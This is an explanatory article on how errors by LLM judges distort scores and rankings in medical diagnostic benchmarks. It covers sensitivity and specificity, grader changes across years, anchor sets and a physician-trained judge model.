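The two judges, Claude and GPT-4o, each ranked the other's model first. Their scores for individual answers had an intraclass correlation of only 0.153, where 1 means perfect agreement. They differed most on Gemini, which had answered some questions with advice meant for a different patient. Claude gave those answers partial credit for good reasoning, while GPT-4o gave them almost no credit.

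Dinc and Ardic deliberately left out human graders, so their study can't show which judge was closer to a physician's standard. They write that both judges placed Gemini and Llama in a lower tier, at 63% or less, but their own table shows that Claude gave Gemini about 90%. The table supports only the narrower conclusion that Gemini came third with one judge and last with the other.

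## How does grader error change a score or a ranking?

A grader lowers a model's score when it rejects a correct answer and raises the score when it accepts an incorrect one. The size of the change depends on how often the grader makes each mistake and on how many of the model's answers were correct. The grader can also rank models in the wrong order if its error rates differ from one model to another.

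### Measured accuracy

Suppose a model's list contains the reference diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It accepts 72 of the 80 correct lists. It also accepts 5% of the 20 incorrect lists, which adds one more. The measured accuracy is therefore 73%, seven points too low. In general:

measured accuracy = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

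With m for measured accuracy, a for true accuracy, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, this becomes:

m = a × Se + (1 − a) × (1 − Sp)

The term before the plus sign is the share of answers that are correct and accepted, and the term after it is the share that are incorrect and accepted. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate how an imperfect test distorts the apparent frequency of a disease. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. "True" accuracy here means accuracy according to the physicians, so the formula shows how far a grader's score departs from that of a particular panel, whether or not the panel was right.

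The 1,176 lists that Hirosawa and colleagues had both GPT-4 and physicians grade show how large the effect can be. The physicians found the diagnosis on 825 lists, an accuracy of 70.2%. GPT-4 found it on 657, an accuracy of 55.9%. The formula gives the same result from GPT-4's error rates:

0.702 × 0.771 + 0.298 × 0.060 = 0.559

GPT-4 and the physicians agreed on 82% of the lists, yet their accuracy figures were more than 14 points apart.

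### Why agreement doesn't show the size of the error

The gap was so large because 189 of GPT-4's 210 grading errors were missed matches and only 21 were false matches. It therefore counted 168 fewer correct lists than the physicians did, or 14.3% of all lists. With 105 errors of each kind, it would still have agreed with the physicians on 82% of lists, but the two accuracy figures would have been identical.

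The rate of disagreement only limits how far the score can move. GPT-4.1, the judge in CPC-Bench, disagreed with physicians on 14% of the lists used to check it. These disagreements could have raised or lowered the measured accuracy on those lists by up to 14 percentage points, or left it unchanged.

Grading errors cancel out only when the grader rejects as many correct answers as it accepts incorrect ones, and equal error rates do not guarantee this. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. If a model is right half the time, the errors cancel. If it is right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 answers the grader rejects nine correct ones and accepts one incorrect one, so the model scores 82%.

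### Strong models lose the most

The next table applies the formula to a grader with a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.94, roughly those of GPT-4 in Hirosawa's study.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0% | +6.0 |
| 20% | 20.2% | +0.2 |
| 40% | 34.4% | −5.6 |
| 60% | 48.6% | −11.4 |
| 80% | 62.8% | −17.2 |
| 100% | 77.0% | −23.0 |

Even a perfect model would score only 77% with this grader. A very weak model would score slightly too high, because it gives the grader few correct answers to miss and many incorrect ones to accept by mistake. The change from too high to too low comes at this accuracy:

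(1 − Sp) ÷ [(1 − Sp) + (1 − Se)]

The crossover point, the true accuracy at which a grader's errors cancel out, is about 21% for this grader, so almost any useful model would score too low. A more lenient grader has a higher crossover point. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%.

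The table also shows that the grader shrinks the gap between models. Models with true accuracies of 60% and 80% are 20 points apart, but their measured accuracies are 48.6% and 62.8%, only 14.2 points apart. The gap shrinks by the same factor wherever the two models are on the scale:

measured gap = true gap × (Se + Sp − 1)

The factor in parentheses is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether an answer is correct, and 0.71 here. As long as J is above zero and the error rates are the same for both models, the better model still scores higher on average, but a J below 1 shrinks its lead, which makes the lead harder to tell from chance.

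The score differences between Hirosawa's three models probably shrank in this way. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues, 2026) used the same lists and gave enough detail to work out the physicians' verdicts for each model, although the total is 823 correct lists instead of 825. The last column is an estimate that assumes GPT-4 had the same error rates on all three sets of lists.

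| Model that wrote the lists | Accuracy according to physicians | Expected accuracy with GPT-4 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.7% | 67.7% |
| Bard | 68.6% | 54.8% |
| LLaMA 2 | 54.6% | 44.8% |

On this estimate, GPT-4's lead over Bard falls from 18 points to 13, but the order stays the same.

### How the better model can lose

A grader can reverse the order if it recognizes one model's correct answers more reliably than another's. In this invented example, only the sensitivity differs:

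| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Grader's sensitivity | 77% | 90% |
| Grader's specificity | 94% | 94% |
| Correct and accepted | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| Incorrect but accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Measured accuracy | 55.7% | 60.6% |

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, derives the general rule that the error in a comparison equals the difference between the errors in the two scores. When a grader lowers model A's score by 14.3 points and model B's by only 4.4, the comparison is off by 9.9 points, and A's true five-point lead becomes a 4.9-point deficit.

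An ordinary validation study could easily miss the problem. If physicians checked equal numbers of answers from A and B and pooled the results, they would agree with the grader on about 87% of them, a typical figure for LLM judges. Reporting the models separately would show 82% agreement for A and 91% for B. A smaller difference in the grader's sensitivity could also reverse the ranking, since B's score would equal A's if the sensitivity for B were 82.5%.

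If a grader's error rates are the same for every model, the models keep their order on average. A ranking that changes with the grader therefore suggests that error rates differ between models, unless the models' scores are so close that a few chance verdicts could swap them. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, graded 11 models with both GPT-5.1 and a judge trained to match physicians' verdicts. GPT-5.1 was stricter with every model. The two rankings were similar overall, but their top threes had only two models in common. The benchmark grades long clinical answers against lists of criteria, so the result may not apply to grading differential diagnoses.

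### What could make the error rates unequal?

Wording is one plausible cause. A strict grader is less likely to miss a match when a model phrases its diagnoses as the journal does than when an equally accurate model uses synonyms or leaves out details. Graders that compare text exactly are especially prone to this error. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, a model could lose points for punctuation alone. Exact matching rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key had an underscore between "entire" and "limb", and rejected a range of numbers written with a dash because the key used a hyphen.

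Longer lists could lower a grader's specificity, because each extra entry is another chance for a false match. Ríos-Hoyo, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid*, tested two models on 75 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. GPT-3.5 gave 30 diagnoses per case on average and GPT-4 about 15. At the 1% false-match rate per entry used in the earlier example, a grader's specificity would be 74% for lists of 30 and 86% for lists of 15. If both models were right in half the cases, false matches would add 13 percentage points to GPT-3.5's score and 7 to GPT-4's.

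Longer answers don't always score higher, though. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, DeepSeek-R1 listed an average of 11.9 diagnoses per case and included the right one in 48% of 100 cases. GPT-4's lists in the *JAMA* study were shorter but included it in 64% of cases. The two studies used different cases and scorers, so this is weak evidence about the effect of length.

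Experiments with other kinds of answers also give mixed results. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) prompted two models to write shorter or longer answers, and scores rose with length for both. But the longer answers may have deserved higher scores because they contained more. By contrast, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges that chose the better of two answers to general questions and found very little preference for the longer one. Checking a list for a diagnosis is a different task. Buckley and colleagues advise researchers to test for this preference whenever they use an LLM judge on a new clinical task.

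A judge may also share some models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used each judge's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it had also given, and underrated stronger ones, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. Some judges especially overrated models from the same company. Shared mistakes should matter less in diagnostic benchmarks, where the judge has the reference diagnosis, but they could still matter if a judge and a model both mistakenly treat two diseases as the same.

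### Has anyone measured it?

The published tests of diagnostic graders generally don't report sensitivity and specificity for each model separately, so we can't tell from them how often unequal errors change a ranking. Hirosawa's study comes close by reporting separate kappas for the lists from GPT-4 (0.47), Bard (0.67) and LLaMA 2 (0.63), but at most these suggest that grader error differs between models.

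The physicians' accuracy figures for each model support the simpler explanation that GPT-4's own lists had a low kappa because most of them were right. If the grader's error rates were the same on all three sets of lists, the kappas would be about 0.44, 0.64 and 0.70. LLaMA 2's kappa is a little below 0.70, but its 95% confidence interval (0.52 to 0.73) includes that value.

Graders with the same kappa can also err in opposite directions. For GPT-4's lists, with a true accuracy of 86.7%, a grader with a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 94% would have a kappa of 0.47 and give a measured accuracy of 69%. A grader with a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 42% would have the same kappa but give a measured accuracy of 92%.

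The SDBench study by Nori and colleagues compared its automated judge's grades with physicians' grades, separately for AI and human diagnoses. The few disagreements could have changed either score by at most about five points. The benchmark's best AI system was right in 85.5% of cases and the doctors in about 20%, so errors of this size could not have changed which was ahead, but they could matter in a comparison between two AI systems.

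Clearer evidence of a reversal comes from outside medicine. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In biology, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's, but the two judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. They were also poor graders overall, with J between 0.09 and 0.67 across the biology and mathematics questions, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 in Hirosawa's study. A reversal this large seems less likely with a good diagnostic judge, but the example shows that it can happen with real answers.

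Crayton found a smaller distortion when comparing prompts instead of models. Crayton measured how often models made unsupported claims about nonexistent films, cities and scientists. The automated grader had an F1 score of 0.916 overall, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. With only 48 answers per prompt, part of that range may be due to chance. In a larger test on matched questions, two of the prompts differed by 9.3 points according to the grader, but by 2.3 according to the reference grader. The reference grader was also a language model, so it's unclear which figure is closer to what human graders would have found.

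### Why more cases don't remove the bias

A confidence interval normally shows how much a score could vary depending on which cases were tested. It narrows as the number of cases grows, but grader bias does not shrink in the same way, because the grader keeps making the same kinds of mistakes on the new cases.

The table shows approximate 95% intervals for a model with a true accuracy of 70.2% and a measured accuracy of 55.9%, the overall figures from Hirosawa's study. The intervals are calculated for a sample in which the measured accuracy is exactly 55.9%.

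| Number of cases | 95% interval for measured accuracy | Includes the true 70.2%? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38% to 74% | Yes |
| 70 | 44% to 68% | No |
| 377 | 51% to 61% | No |
| 10,000 | 55% to 57% | No |

The interval from 30 cases includes the true accuracy only because it is so wide. With 10,000 cases, the score is very precise but still 14 points too low. Adding cases gives a more precise estimate of the score this grader would give, which differs from accuracy as judged by physicians. Researchers can correct the bias if they know the grader's error rates, but they need physicians' verdicts to estimate those rates.

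Running the same judge several times on each answer can average out verdicts that change from run to run, but it doesn't correct consistent errors, such as always rejecting a certain synonym.

Published confidence intervals often leave out the uncertainty from grader error. In one CPC-Bench task, Buckley and colleagues gave o3 and GPT-4o only the first event in each of 377 cases. The correct diagnosis was on o3's list of diagnoses in 27% of cases (95% confidence interval 23% to 32%) and on GPT-4o's in 24% (20% to 29%). These intervals don't account for errors by GPT-4.1, which graded the lists.

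### Small gaps between strong models

The more correct answers a model gives, the more of them a grader can wrongly reject. Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases, and the grader accepts 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 94% of wrong ones (its specificity). In every 100 cases, the grader records about 18 failures, but nine of them are correct answers.

Because the grader causes so many of the failures, a slight difference in its sensitivity between models can erase a small lead. The next table shows what share of a weaker model's correct answers the grader would have to recognize for that model to tie with the one at 90%.

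| Weaker model's true accuracy | True gap (points) | Sensitivity needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 1 | 90.9% |
| 88% | 2 | 91.9% |
| 85% | 5 | 94.9% |
| 80% | 10 | Impossible, over 100% |

Differences in the grader's sensitivity would not erase a ten-point lead here, but a two-point lead disappears if the grader is about two percentage points more likely to recognize the weaker model's correct answers.

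On SDBench, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% on its own and 79.9% in one of the cheaper settings of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system, a difference of four cases out of 304. The judge disagreed with physicians on 4.5% of the diagnoses in the validation test. At that rate, it would disagree with them on about 14 of the 304 cases. Many of those errors might cancel out, since two systems built on o3 will often give the same diagnosis and get the same verdict. But a few errors that affected only one system could close the gap or reverse it. The main advantage Nori and colleagues report for that setting is its lower cost, $2,397 per case against $7,850 for o3 alone, which doesn't depend on such a small difference in accuracy.

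Checking that a grader treats two strong models equally takes a lot of physician time. Researchers would need about 3,200 correct answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity between 90% and 92%, at the usual 5% significance level and with separate samples. The SDBench validation test had 112 answers in total, including the incorrect ones.

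## Can diagnostic scores from different years be compared?

Published accuracy on CPC cases rose from 64% for GPT-4 in 2023 to 84% for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The models probably improved, but the tests changed too. Researchers rarely keep the cases, text, number of answers and grader the same from one study to the next.

Brodeur and colleagues show results from 2012 to 2024 on one bar chart, sorted by year, and took the figures for other programs from earlier papers. A reader who compares these scores directly could conclude that GPT-4 was a step backward, because Fritz and colleagues had already reported 68% for an older diagnostic program in 2022.

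### Published scores side by side

Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, appears twice in the table below. One score comes from *Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025), in which physicians graded the model on the 70 cases from the *JAMA* study. The other, its CPC-Bench score, comes from *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper that introduced the benchmark.

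The newest results are from *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, November 2026), which tested seven models on 1,000 case reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 1992 and 2026. Each model diagnosed every case twice, once given the whole record at the start and once given only a single sentence, after which it had to question a simulated patient and request tests.

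| First published | Model | Cases | Text supplied | Answers allowed | Grader | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 70 | Case presentation | Open list, about 9 entries | Physicians | 64% listed, 39% first |
| 2023 | AMIE | 302 | Case presentation, no images or tables | 10 | Med-PaLM 2 | 59% listed, 29% first |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 143 | Case presentation | Open list | Physicians | 78.3% listed, 52% first |
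| 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | 70 | Case presentation | Open list | Physicians | 70% listed, 41% first |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B (CPC-Bench) | 377 | Case presentation | 10 | GPT-4.1 | 58% listed |
| 2025 | o3 (CPC-Bench) | 377 | Case presentation | 10 | GPT-4.1 | 84% listed, 60% first |
| 2025 | GPT-4o (SDBench) | 304 | Short summary, then replies to its requests | 1 | o3 | 49.3% |
| 2025 | o3 (SDBench) | 304 | Same | 1 | o3 | 78.6% |
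| 2025 | MAI-DxO (SDBench) | 304 | Same | 1 | o3 | Up to 85.5% |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Luna (Hx2Dx) | 1,000 | Whole record, with images | 1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Luna (Hx2Dx) | 1,000 | One sentence, then replies to its requests | 1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 47.4% |
| 2026 | GLM 5.3 Flash (Hx2Dx) | 1,000 | Same | 1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 54.4% |

### Which scores can be compared?

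Two scores are comparable when they come from the same cases, input, answer format and grader. The two CPC-Bench rows meet that standard, and so do the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro (78%) and Claude 4 Sonnet (69%), which come from the same test. The SDBench rows are comparable with one another, as are the last two Hx2Dx rows. The GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 scores on the 70 cases are nearly comparable because overlapping groups of physicians graded them, though more than a year apart.

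Comparing most other pairs of scores is misleading. The clearest evidence comes from a single model that took two different tests, because any difference between its scores must come from the tests or from chance. On CPC-Bench, o3's first diagnosis was right in 60% of cases. On SDBench, where it could give only one diagnosis, it was right in 78.6%. A model on SDBench can order the biopsy or culture that settles the case, while the CPC-Bench text stops before the final tests. The judges and their matching rules also differ.

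When physicians graded Llama 3.1, its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 70% of the 70 older cases and 73% of 22 newer ones. On CPC-Bench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, it scored 58%. Harder cases, a different prompt, a stricter grader and chance could each explain part of the difference.

The scores of 84% for o3 on CPC-Bench and 83.9% for GPT-6 Luna on Hx2Dx are nearly equal but measure different things. o3 had ten guesses and no final test results. GPT-6 Luna had one guess but received every documented result, including tissue findings, and answers the judge rated partly correct counted as successes.

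GPT-6 Luna's 47.4% in the conversational test, compared with o3's earlier 78.6% on SDBench, may also reflect differences between the simulations and the models rather than a decline in models' ability to work through a case. If a model requests a test that the patient never had, SDBench supplies a plausible invented result, while Hx2Dx reports the test as unavailable. Hx2Dx also stops the encounter after 50 turns. GPT-6 Luna is a small model, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement for GPT-5 nano.

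Scores published under the same model name can differ widely. GPT-4 put the right diagnosis first in 39% of the *JAMA* cases but in only 22% of the 75 cases that Ríos-Hoyo and colleagues used. This makes a published GPT-4 score an unreliable baseline. *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* compares DeepSeek-R1's results on 100 cases from 2022 to 2025 with GPT-4's published results on a mostly different set. Statistical tests in such a comparison account for chance, but not for differences in cases or scorers.

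Comparisons with doctors can have the same weakness. For CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues compared o3's score of 84% with 45% for physicians who could search the internet. The physicians' score comes from the AMIE study, which used different cases and a different judge. The 39-point gap is probably too large for grading alone to explain, but its exact size doesn't mean much.

### A new grader can make an unchanged model look better

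Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 60% two years in a row. The formula for measured accuracy gives it a score of 48.6% with a grader that has a sensitivity of 0.77 and a specificity of 0.94. If the researchers switch to a grader with 0.95 for both in the second year, the score rises to 59.0%, an apparent gain of more than ten points.

A change of grader can also exaggerate a real improvement or hide it:

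| True accuracy | Change of grader | Measured accuracy | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, then 60% | Strict to accurate | 48.6%, then 59.0% | 10.4 |
| 60%, then 70% | Strict to accurate | 48.6%, then 68.0% | 19.4 |
| 60%, then 75% | Accurate to strict | 59.0%, then 59.3% | 0.3 |

In the last row, the model gets 15 more cases right out of every 100, and its score barely moves.

Differences of this size are realistic. In Buckley and colleagues' comparison of judges, Claude Opus 4.6 gave CPC answers a mean score nine points lower than GPT-5 did. Switching a benchmark's judge from GPT-5 to Claude would have lowered its mean score by that much without any change in the answers.

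### How graders change

A company can update a hosted model while a study is under way. Hirosawa and colleagues had GPT-4 grade their lists of diagnoses between September 11 and October 6, 2023, using the versions dated August 3 and September 25. GPT-4's own lists came from an older version, dated March 24. The researchers mention the versions as a possible reason for differences in agreement, but they don't report grades separately for the two grading versions.

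The name "GPT-4" alone doesn't identify a single model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the short name "gpt-4" alongside the June 2023 version. The March 2023 version had a separate name and was shut down in March 2026.

Retirement forces researchers to change graders whether they want to or not. OpenAI has set shutdown dates for several models that judge medical benchmarks:

| Model | Role | Shutdown date | Recommended replacement |
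|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Judge in SDBench | December 11, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| GPT-5 mini | Judge in *ROUNDS* | December 11, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| GPT-4.1 | Judge in CPC-Bench | January 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-5.1 | Judge in *ClinConsensus* and for Lopez and colleagues | April 1, 2027 | GPT-6 Sol |

Besides its judge, SDBench also loses o4-mini, which answers the tested model's questions about the patient. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini's shutdown for October 23, 2026. A team adding a new model to the SDBench results therefore has to replace both the judge and o4-mini, and each replacement could change the score.

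Two teams that follow OpenAI's advice on replacing a judge model could still end up with different judges if they switch a few months apart. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol in place of o3, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. Teams may also have little time to compare the old judge with the new one. OpenAI gave only three months' notice of GPT-4.1's retirement.

Editing the prompt changes the grader even if the model stays the same. When Buckley and colleagues added five physician-scored examples to the prompt for Qwen3-32B, its agreement with physicians on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. The examples were meant to help, and a team that didn't check the agreement could easily have kept them.

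Changing the cut-off for a correct answer can affect scores more than any of these. o1-preview's score rises from 78.3% to 97.9% if very close and potentially helpful diagnoses also count. In Hx2Dx's conversational test of 1,000 cases, GLM 5.3 Flash scores 54.4% if partly correct answers count and 36.6% if they don't, while GPT-6 Luna falls from 47.4% to 27.6%. Ravenda and colleagues count partly correct answers because the right disease category can still lead a patient to the right specialist and tests. This is reasonable, but a later study that didn't count them could report a score almost 20 points lower for the same answers.

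### Grading old and new models together

The most direct solution is to give an old and a new model the same cases and have one grader mark both sets of answers at the same time. A strict grader will usually be strict with both. McDuff and colleagues did this with AMIE and GPT-4.

The emergency-room experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is an especially good example because the same two physicians graded every list of diagnoses blind. GPT-4o, the newer o1 and two doctors produced the lists, each with at most five entries. o1 did better than GPT-4o overall, giving the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases at triage, 72.4% after the emergency physician's evaluation and 81.6% at admission. The cases came from private hospital records, so neither model is likely to have seen the answers in training.

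Reusing the same CPC cases keeps their difficulty constant, but a newer model may have been trained on the published solutions. Most of GPT-4's training data predates the publication of most of the 70 *JAMA* cases, whereas o1-preview came out two years after the last of them. Brodeur and colleagues checked for memorization by splitting their 143 cases at o1-preview's training cutoff. Accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before the cutoff and 73.5% on those published after. The difference was not statistically significant, but the later group seems to have had only 34 cases, so the check could have missed a moderate effect. Llama 3.1 did slightly better on the 22 cases published after its training, which is somewhat reassuring.

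Grading old and new models together also requires the old model's answers. OpenAI shut down o1-preview in July 2025, nine months before the study of it appeared in *Science*. Researchers can no longer generate answers from it through OpenAI's standard service, so future comparisons will depend on saved ones. Open models such as Llama 3.1 are more useful as long-term reference points, because researchers can keep a copy and run it on new cases.

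### Reusing the same physicians

The panels that graded GPT-4 and o1-preview both included Kanjee and Rodman. Rodman and Byron Crowe scored Llama 3.1, and both had also scored GPT-4's lists. This overlap makes the scores much more comparable than if three unrelated panels had graded the models, but a different pair did the scoring each time.

The physicians' standards could also have drifted, because each pair scored only the new model's answers and reused GPT-4's scores from 2023. The scorers agreed on 66% of GPT-4's lists and 78% of Llama's. Llama's lists may have been easier to grade, or the physicians may have become more consistent with practice. They could have distinguished these explanations by rescoring some of GPT-4's old lists, mixed in with the new ones, without knowing the source of each list.

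On the 70 cases, Buckley and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 listed the diagnosis in 49 and GPT-4 in 45. A difference of four cases could easily be chance (P = 0.35), and a slight change in the physicians' standards could also produce it. Llama's 49 include the case of Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, for which its entry omitted both organs, and GPT-4's 45 include an answer of "syphilis" for a case of neurosyphilis. Both answers got the full score of 5, but a stricter pair of physicians might have given either one a 4.

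The comparison with o1-preview is more convincing. That model scored higher than GPT-4 in 17 of the 70 cases, lower in five and the same in 48, so grading standards would have to have changed a fair amount to reverse the result.

### Regrading an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of old answers that researchers grade again whenever the grader changes. The answers are the same, so any change in their score comes from the grader.

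For example, suppose a team keeps 300 old differentials as an anchor set. The new judge passes 36 that the old judge failed and fails 6 that the old judge passed, so the score on the set rises by 30 answers, or ten percentage points. If a new model then scores 15 points higher under the new judge than last year's model did under the old one, most of that gain probably comes from the change of judge.

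The correction's margin of error is about four points either way with 300 answers, and about two with 1,200 answers and the same rate of changed verdicts. An anchor set of a few dozen answers would reveal only drastic changes.

Subtracting the same ten points from every model would also be a mistake, because the effect of a new grader depends on how many answers are right:

change in score = a × (new Se − old Se) + (1 − a) × (old Sp − new Sp)

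The symbols are the same as in the formula for measured accuracy. In the earlier example, switching from the strict grader to the accurate one raises the score by 4.7 points for a model that is right 30% of the time, 10.4 at 60% and 16.1 at 90%. A correction based on GPT-4's old answers would therefore be too small for a much stronger model. An anchor set needs answers from both weak and strong models, preferably with physicians' verdicts so that researchers can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately.

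The set of answers used to check a judge should also be updated from time to time, because a judge may grade short lists of diagnoses from 2023 well and still be too lenient with a later model's longer, more detailed answers. If the old judge is still available, researchers can directly measure the effect of changing judges by having both grade the new model's answers. After the old judge is shut down, researchers can use only its saved verdicts.

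GRAND-ROUNDS could serve as an anchor set for CPC grading because it combines physicians' scores from the studies of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and o1-preview. The public release covers 4,339 graded answers across several tasks. Buckley and colleagues also suggest using PrecepTron, their calibrated judge, to score new models by the original physicians' standards. Researchers can keep a downloaded copy, so they won't lose access to it as they could with a hosted model. But PrecepTron learned those standards from older models' answers, and it would reproduce any leniency in the original scores.

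### Did the models improve, and by how much?

The case for improvement doesn't depend on comparing scores from different graders. Several studies tested an older and a newer model on the same cases with the same judge or overlapping physicians:

| Older and newer model | Cases | Grader | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and o1-preview | 70 CPC cases | Overlapping physicians, 4s and 5s count | 15.7 |
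| Llama 3.1 and o3 | 377 CPC cases | GPT-4.1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | 304 CPC cases, interactive | o3 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 76 emergency-room patients | Same two physicians, blinded | Plotted only |

All four favor the newer model, and they have different weaknesses. Memorization could have helped o1-preview on the CPC cases but probably not o1 in the emergency room. A change in physicians' standards can't explain the CPC-Bench result, and grader bias is unlikely to. If Llama 3.1 and o3 were equally accurate and false matches were rare, GPT-4.1 would have to mark Llama's correct answers as correct only 69% as often as o3's to produce the gap in their scores. Published tests of diagnostic judges don't suggest a bias that large.

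The improvement varies by test. On the six diagnostic cases with the 19-point rubric, GPT-4's median score was already 92%, which left little room to show progress. The median for o1-preview was 97%. The estimated difference between the two models was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −19 to 28.

The size of the improvement is much less certain. For GPT-4 and o1-preview, the published P value of 0.015 is consistent with 14 cases in which only o1-preview succeeded and three in which only GPT-4 did. That split would give a 95% interval of about 5 to 27 points around the 15.7-point gain. The interval doesn't account for any drift in the physicians' grading standards.

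o3's 29.3-point lead over GPT-4o on SDBench reflects both better diagnosis and better (or simply more) investigation. Nori and colleagues estimate that o3's tests and visits cost $7,850 per case, compared with $2,745 for GPT-4o. Some of o3's lead may come from tests that GPT-4o never ordered.

Estimates of o3's lead over GPT-4 on CPC cases depend on which scores one uses. Subtracting GPT-4's 64% from o3's 84% gives 20 points, but physicians graded GPT-4's answers, while GPT-4.1 graded o3's. Llama 3.1 was graded both ways, so it allows an indirect comparison. It scored 6 points above GPT-4 when physicians graded and 26 below o3 when GPT-4.1 graded, which implies a lead of about 32 points for o3. That estimate is also rough, because it adds gaps from two graders and two sets of cases, and the six-point gap may be due to chance.

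## How can automated grading be made repeatable?

Repeatable grading needs a judge that stays the same from year to year, and hosted models rarely do. But a fixed judge also keeps making the same errors, so researchers need either a judge whose verdicts closely match physicians' or a good estimate of how much the verdicts differ.

### Training a judge on physicians' scores

An open model stays available because anyone can keep a copy and run it again. Buckley and colleagues trained one, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to imitate physicians' grading. The resulting model, PrecepTron, runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card, so a hospital can use it without sending patient records to an outside company.

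The training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model's weights unchanged and adds a small correction to each of its large weight matrices. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, and training adjusts only those. With thin matrices of the size used for PrecepTron, correcting a 5,000-by-5,000 weight matrix requires training 160,000 numbers instead of 25 million. Buckley and colleagues suspect that limiting the number of trainable values, together with a short training run, keeps the model from memorizing its few examples.

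Each training example pairs the judge's usual prompt with the physicians' score from GRAND-ROUNDS, the collection of those scores. For each task, Buckley and colleagues trained the judge on a fifth of the cases, or on two cases if the task had fewer than ten, and tested it on the rest. This gave between 2 and 46 training cases per task. Several models and clinicians had answered each case, so there were more scored answers than cases. For example, the two training cases for the diagnostic-reasoning task supplied 93 scored answers.

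Most answers in such a collection have high scores, so a judge can do well in training by scoring nearly everything high. To prevent this, Buckley and colleagues sorted the examples into low, middle and high scores and repeated those in the smaller groups up to five times. On consultation notes, κ averaged 0.72 with this balanced resampling and 0.51 without it. On CPC cases, it made no clear difference (0.73 and 0.74). On the Bond scale, 4s and 5s both fall in the high group, so the method doesn't balance the two scores that usually decide whether a list counts as correct.

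The table shows agreement with physicians before and after training, with quadratically weighted κ in parentheses. Agreement means that the two scores differ by at most one point on the Bond scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other tasks.

| Task | Qwen3-32B | PrecepTron | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC cases | 82% (0.55) | 92% (0.71) | 92% (0.68) |
| Emergency-room cases | 87% (0.68) | 91% (0.60) | 88% (0.66) |
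| Diagnostic reasoning | 46% (0.62) | 61% (0.80) | 67% (0.92) |
| Consultation notes | 76% (0.54) | 81% (0.80) | 77% (0.83) |
| Treatment decisions | 72% (0.75) | 80% (0.78) | 95% (0.90) |

Percent agreement rose on all five tasks and reached the physicians' level on CPC cases, but κ fell on emergency-room cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no training on these scores, agreed with physicians on 68% of the diagnostic-reasoning answers.

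Changing only the prompt would be cheaper, but it was less reliable. Adding five scored examples helped on some tasks but lowered agreement on consultation notes. GEPA, a program that tests different versions of a prompt to find a better one, lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. Buckley and colleagues tried both methods only with Qwen3-32B, so a stronger model might make better use of the examples. Bokov and colleagues also searched for better instructions, but this did not improve the grading of final conclusions.

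### Does PrecepTron reproduce physicians' results?

Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to re-score answers that physicians had graded in five studies, excluding cases in its training data. The main findings held in all five. GPT-4 again did well on the *JAMA* cases of Kanjee and colleagues. In the emergency-room study, accuracy again rose from triage to admission, and o1 was about as accurate as the doctors. The other three studies compared language models with clinicians on consultation notes, diagnostic reasoning and treatment decisions.

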